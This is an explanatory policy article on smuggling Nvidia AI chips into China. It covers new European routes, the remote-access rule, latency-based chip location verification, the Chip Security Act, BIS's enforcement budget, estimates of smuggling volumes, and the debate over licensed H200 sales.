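People in the trade told the Financial Times that smugglers have begun buying chips in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark and shipping them through Hong Kong. TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* summarises their account. The interviewees said the shift began in late 2025 and had sped up in recent months. It therefore started well before the remote-access rule, as a response to earlier American pressure on Southeast Asia.

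The new route through Europe is worse for buyers. Complete training servers used to come through Southeast Asia, while Europe mostly supplies individual chips that someone in China has to build into working systems. The traders also described the European route as smaller and less reliable.

A chip smuggled on its own has the same peak speed as one in a finished server, but it may perform worse in use. Data-centre chips need a special board to exchange data at full speed, and a workshop has to find one, fit the chips and test the assembly. Any faults or slow links matter mainly in large training runs. Enforcement in Southeast Asia has therefore lowered the quality of some smuggled chips as well as raising their price.

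### Does the rule increase smuggling?

The remote-access rule could increase demand for smuggled chips, because companies that lose their rented chips still have models to train. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented roughly 1 million H100e. If they lost access to all of it and tried to replace a quarter with smuggled hardware, they would want about 256,000 H100e, more than four fifths of what ChinaTalk estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. The rise in Chinese B300 rents after the rule fits this prediction.

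However, the rental business also gave smugglers cover. Before the rule, a little-known company in Singapore or Malaysia could order thousands of servers and explain that it had Chinese tenants, which was often true. Suppliers had no legal reason to refuse. Megaspeed's contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary show how hard it was to tell a large rental company from a front for smuggling. The same order now needs a licence, and the Chinese tenants give BIS a reason to examine it closely.

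The two effects probably occur at different times. Demand rises at once, and thousands of B300s are already in Asia without the customers their owners expected. Some of those owners have loans to repay, and Chinese buyers will pay far more than anyone else. The risk of diversion is therefore high over the next few months.

After that, the loss of cover should matter more. However strong demand is, buyers can't get servers that suppliers no longer ship to the region, and single chips from Europe are a poor replacement for orders like Megaspeed's. The effect depends on BIS checking licence applications properly, because a front company that obtains a licence would have better cover than before.

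Chinese companies may also divide their work differently. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects them to train at home and run inference abroad. The 12-million limit allows this because inference can run on scattered lots of chips.

### Checking where a chip is

The rule depends on suppliers knowing their customers. Location verification instead relies on evidence from the chip, using the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

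The check needs a secret key inside the chip and a server, often called a landmark, in a known place. The server sends the chip a new random number each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. Each chip has its own key, so the signature identifies the chip that replied.

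Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore comes from at most 1,000 kilometres away. Cable detours and the time the chip needs to sign delay the reply, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never nearer. If part of the path could be a radio link, a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in air, which gives a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

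The table shows the conclusions that a landmark server in Singapore could support. The nearest part of China's main territory is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance in fibre | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is in Singapore or close by |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip is not in Hainan or mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | The chip could be in southern China, or nearby on a slow connection |

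A fast reply rules out distant locations, but a slow one rules out very little, so the check can prove that a chip is outside China but not that it is inside. An honest owner with a poor connection may also fail the check. Using more landmark servers narrows the possible locations, because the chip must be within range of every server that gets a fast reply.

Malaysia is a good place for this method because it is far from China. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply from a chip within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. Ordinary network delays can take up most of that time.

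Location checks would have helped in the cases described earlier. The replicas that prosecutors say stood in for Supermicro servers had no working chips to sign a reply. An inspector could also have requested replies from Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips. Nvidia said the missing hardware was in storage, and a chip without power cannot send a reply. But the owner could have connected a random sample for a day, which would have been much stronger evidence than showing an inspector boxes in a warehouse.

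Location checks do not show who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia would pass even if all its users were in Beijing, so the checks do not replace the remote-access rule. They also do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to take part. The main benefit would come from new chips, if manufacturers build in the check and someone follows up when a chip stops responding.

### The Chip Security Act and the fear of back doors

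Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. As introduced, it would require location verification for controlled chips within six months of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted to an unauthorized location. Published accounts conflict on how far the bill has advanced in Congress.

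In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install the software, which would work first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia presented it mainly as a tool for monitoring the health of large numbers of chips. Smugglers will not install it, but it can help honest data centres satisfy their suppliers and bankers.

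Chinese officials object to tracking of any kind. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20 (hidden ways for an outsider to access or control the chip), citing American proposals for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have any, since hackers could exploit them too.

A location check doesn't require a kill switch, because the chip only has to sign a number and the server gains no power to turn it off. But an owner can't easily confirm that the chip's closed software does nothing else, so the suspicion of a kill switch has some basis. That suspicion is also convenient for the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy Huawei's chips. Compulsory checks would give China another argument for refusing lawful imports.

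### BIS's budget and the sums at stake

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, up from $191 million the year before. That budget also pays for licensing and for controls on goods from aircraft parts to chemicals, so only part of it goes to enforcement, and a smaller part to AI chips. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

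The front company in the Supermicro case bought servers worth more than ten times the agency's yearly budget in two years. At late November's price gap of about $2.45 million per B300 server, smuggling 96 servers would earn a gross margin as large as that budget.

Trade figures suggest the traffic is much larger than this. Nanos and colleagues find signs of at least $11 billion in AI servers reaching China in 2026 through routes that don't appear in the exporting countries' records. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. This is mainly because many servers are shipped indirectly, and China records where a server was made while Taiwan records its first destination.

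As with the Malaysian trade gap, some of these could be ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues argue that the average declared price, between $350,000 and $450,000 for servers from Malaysia and Indonesia, is far too high for ordinary servers. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips. If all the chips were B200s or B300s, they would add more than 500,000 H100e in one year, slightly above Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025.

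The same article says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At Nvidia's specified server power, that is 1.2 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 2.1 million if all were B200s. This is two to three times Epoch's median for smuggling through 2025. The SemiAnalysis figure extends into 2026, relies partly on private data, and may include chips such as the H20 that were legal to sell when shipped. It still makes the low end of Epoch's range harder to defend.

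More enforcement looks cheap compared with these sums. If Congress doubled BIS's budget and the extra money prevented one series of shipments like the $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro indictment, each H100e kept out of China would cost between about $8,400 and $15,700, at most about half the price of an H200. The real cost would be higher if buyers found some of the chips elsewhere.

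BIS will need some extra money just to keep up with its workload. The new rule adds licence applications for five countries, monthly reports and an unknown number of data centres with Chinese customers, and staff who handle this work cannot also inspect warehouses.

### Stricter enforcement or more lawful sales

Supporters of stricter enforcement want Congress and BIS to close the remaining gaps. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the remote-access rule and said that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the committee. Supporters see smuggling as a sign that the controls lack staff and penalties, and argue that each gap the government closes forces buyers onto slower, more expensive and less reliable routes. The European route is some evidence for this.

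Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025. He argues that Chinese developers will build AI in any case and that America gains if they use American chips and software. Others argue more narrowly that companies have less reason to smuggle chips if they can buy them legally. TechSpot reports that smuggling has grown partly because the licensed H200s never arrived in the expected numbers. Large sales of smuggled chips in mid-2025 also followed the American ban on the H20, but B200s became available in quantity around then, so the ban may not have been the cause.

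Lawful sales could well reduce smuggling and still leave China with more computing power. If a company buys 10,000 licensed H200s and gives up 5,000 smuggled ones, it ends up with 5,000 more chips. Even if each licensed chip replaced a smuggled one, China would have no less computing power than before.

Licensed H200s would also provide about four times as much computing power as smuggled B300s for the same money, not counting the cost of the rest of the H200 server. At $3 million per server, $100 million buys 264 smuggled B300s, or about 600 to 660 H100e. At $30,000 per chip plus the 25% American fee, it buys nearly 2,700 licensed H200s.

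The case for lawful sales therefore has to rest on other benefits. One is revenue for the American government. Its 25% share of the $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales that Nvidia reported for one quarter would be $600 million, more than twice BIS's annual budget. The government also learns who has the chips. Lawful sales might also keep more Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software, though China would be trying to replace foreign hardware either way.

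A middle course is to sell China chips a generation or two behind the best, roughly as the H200 policy does, while enforcing the ban on newer ones. This requires the US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia to agree to the sales, but Beijing and Nvidia have both held back H200s. One data centre executive cited by TechSpot said Nvidia had also told Chinese customers it was unlikely to ship the RTX Pro 5500 until it had reviewed its business in China.
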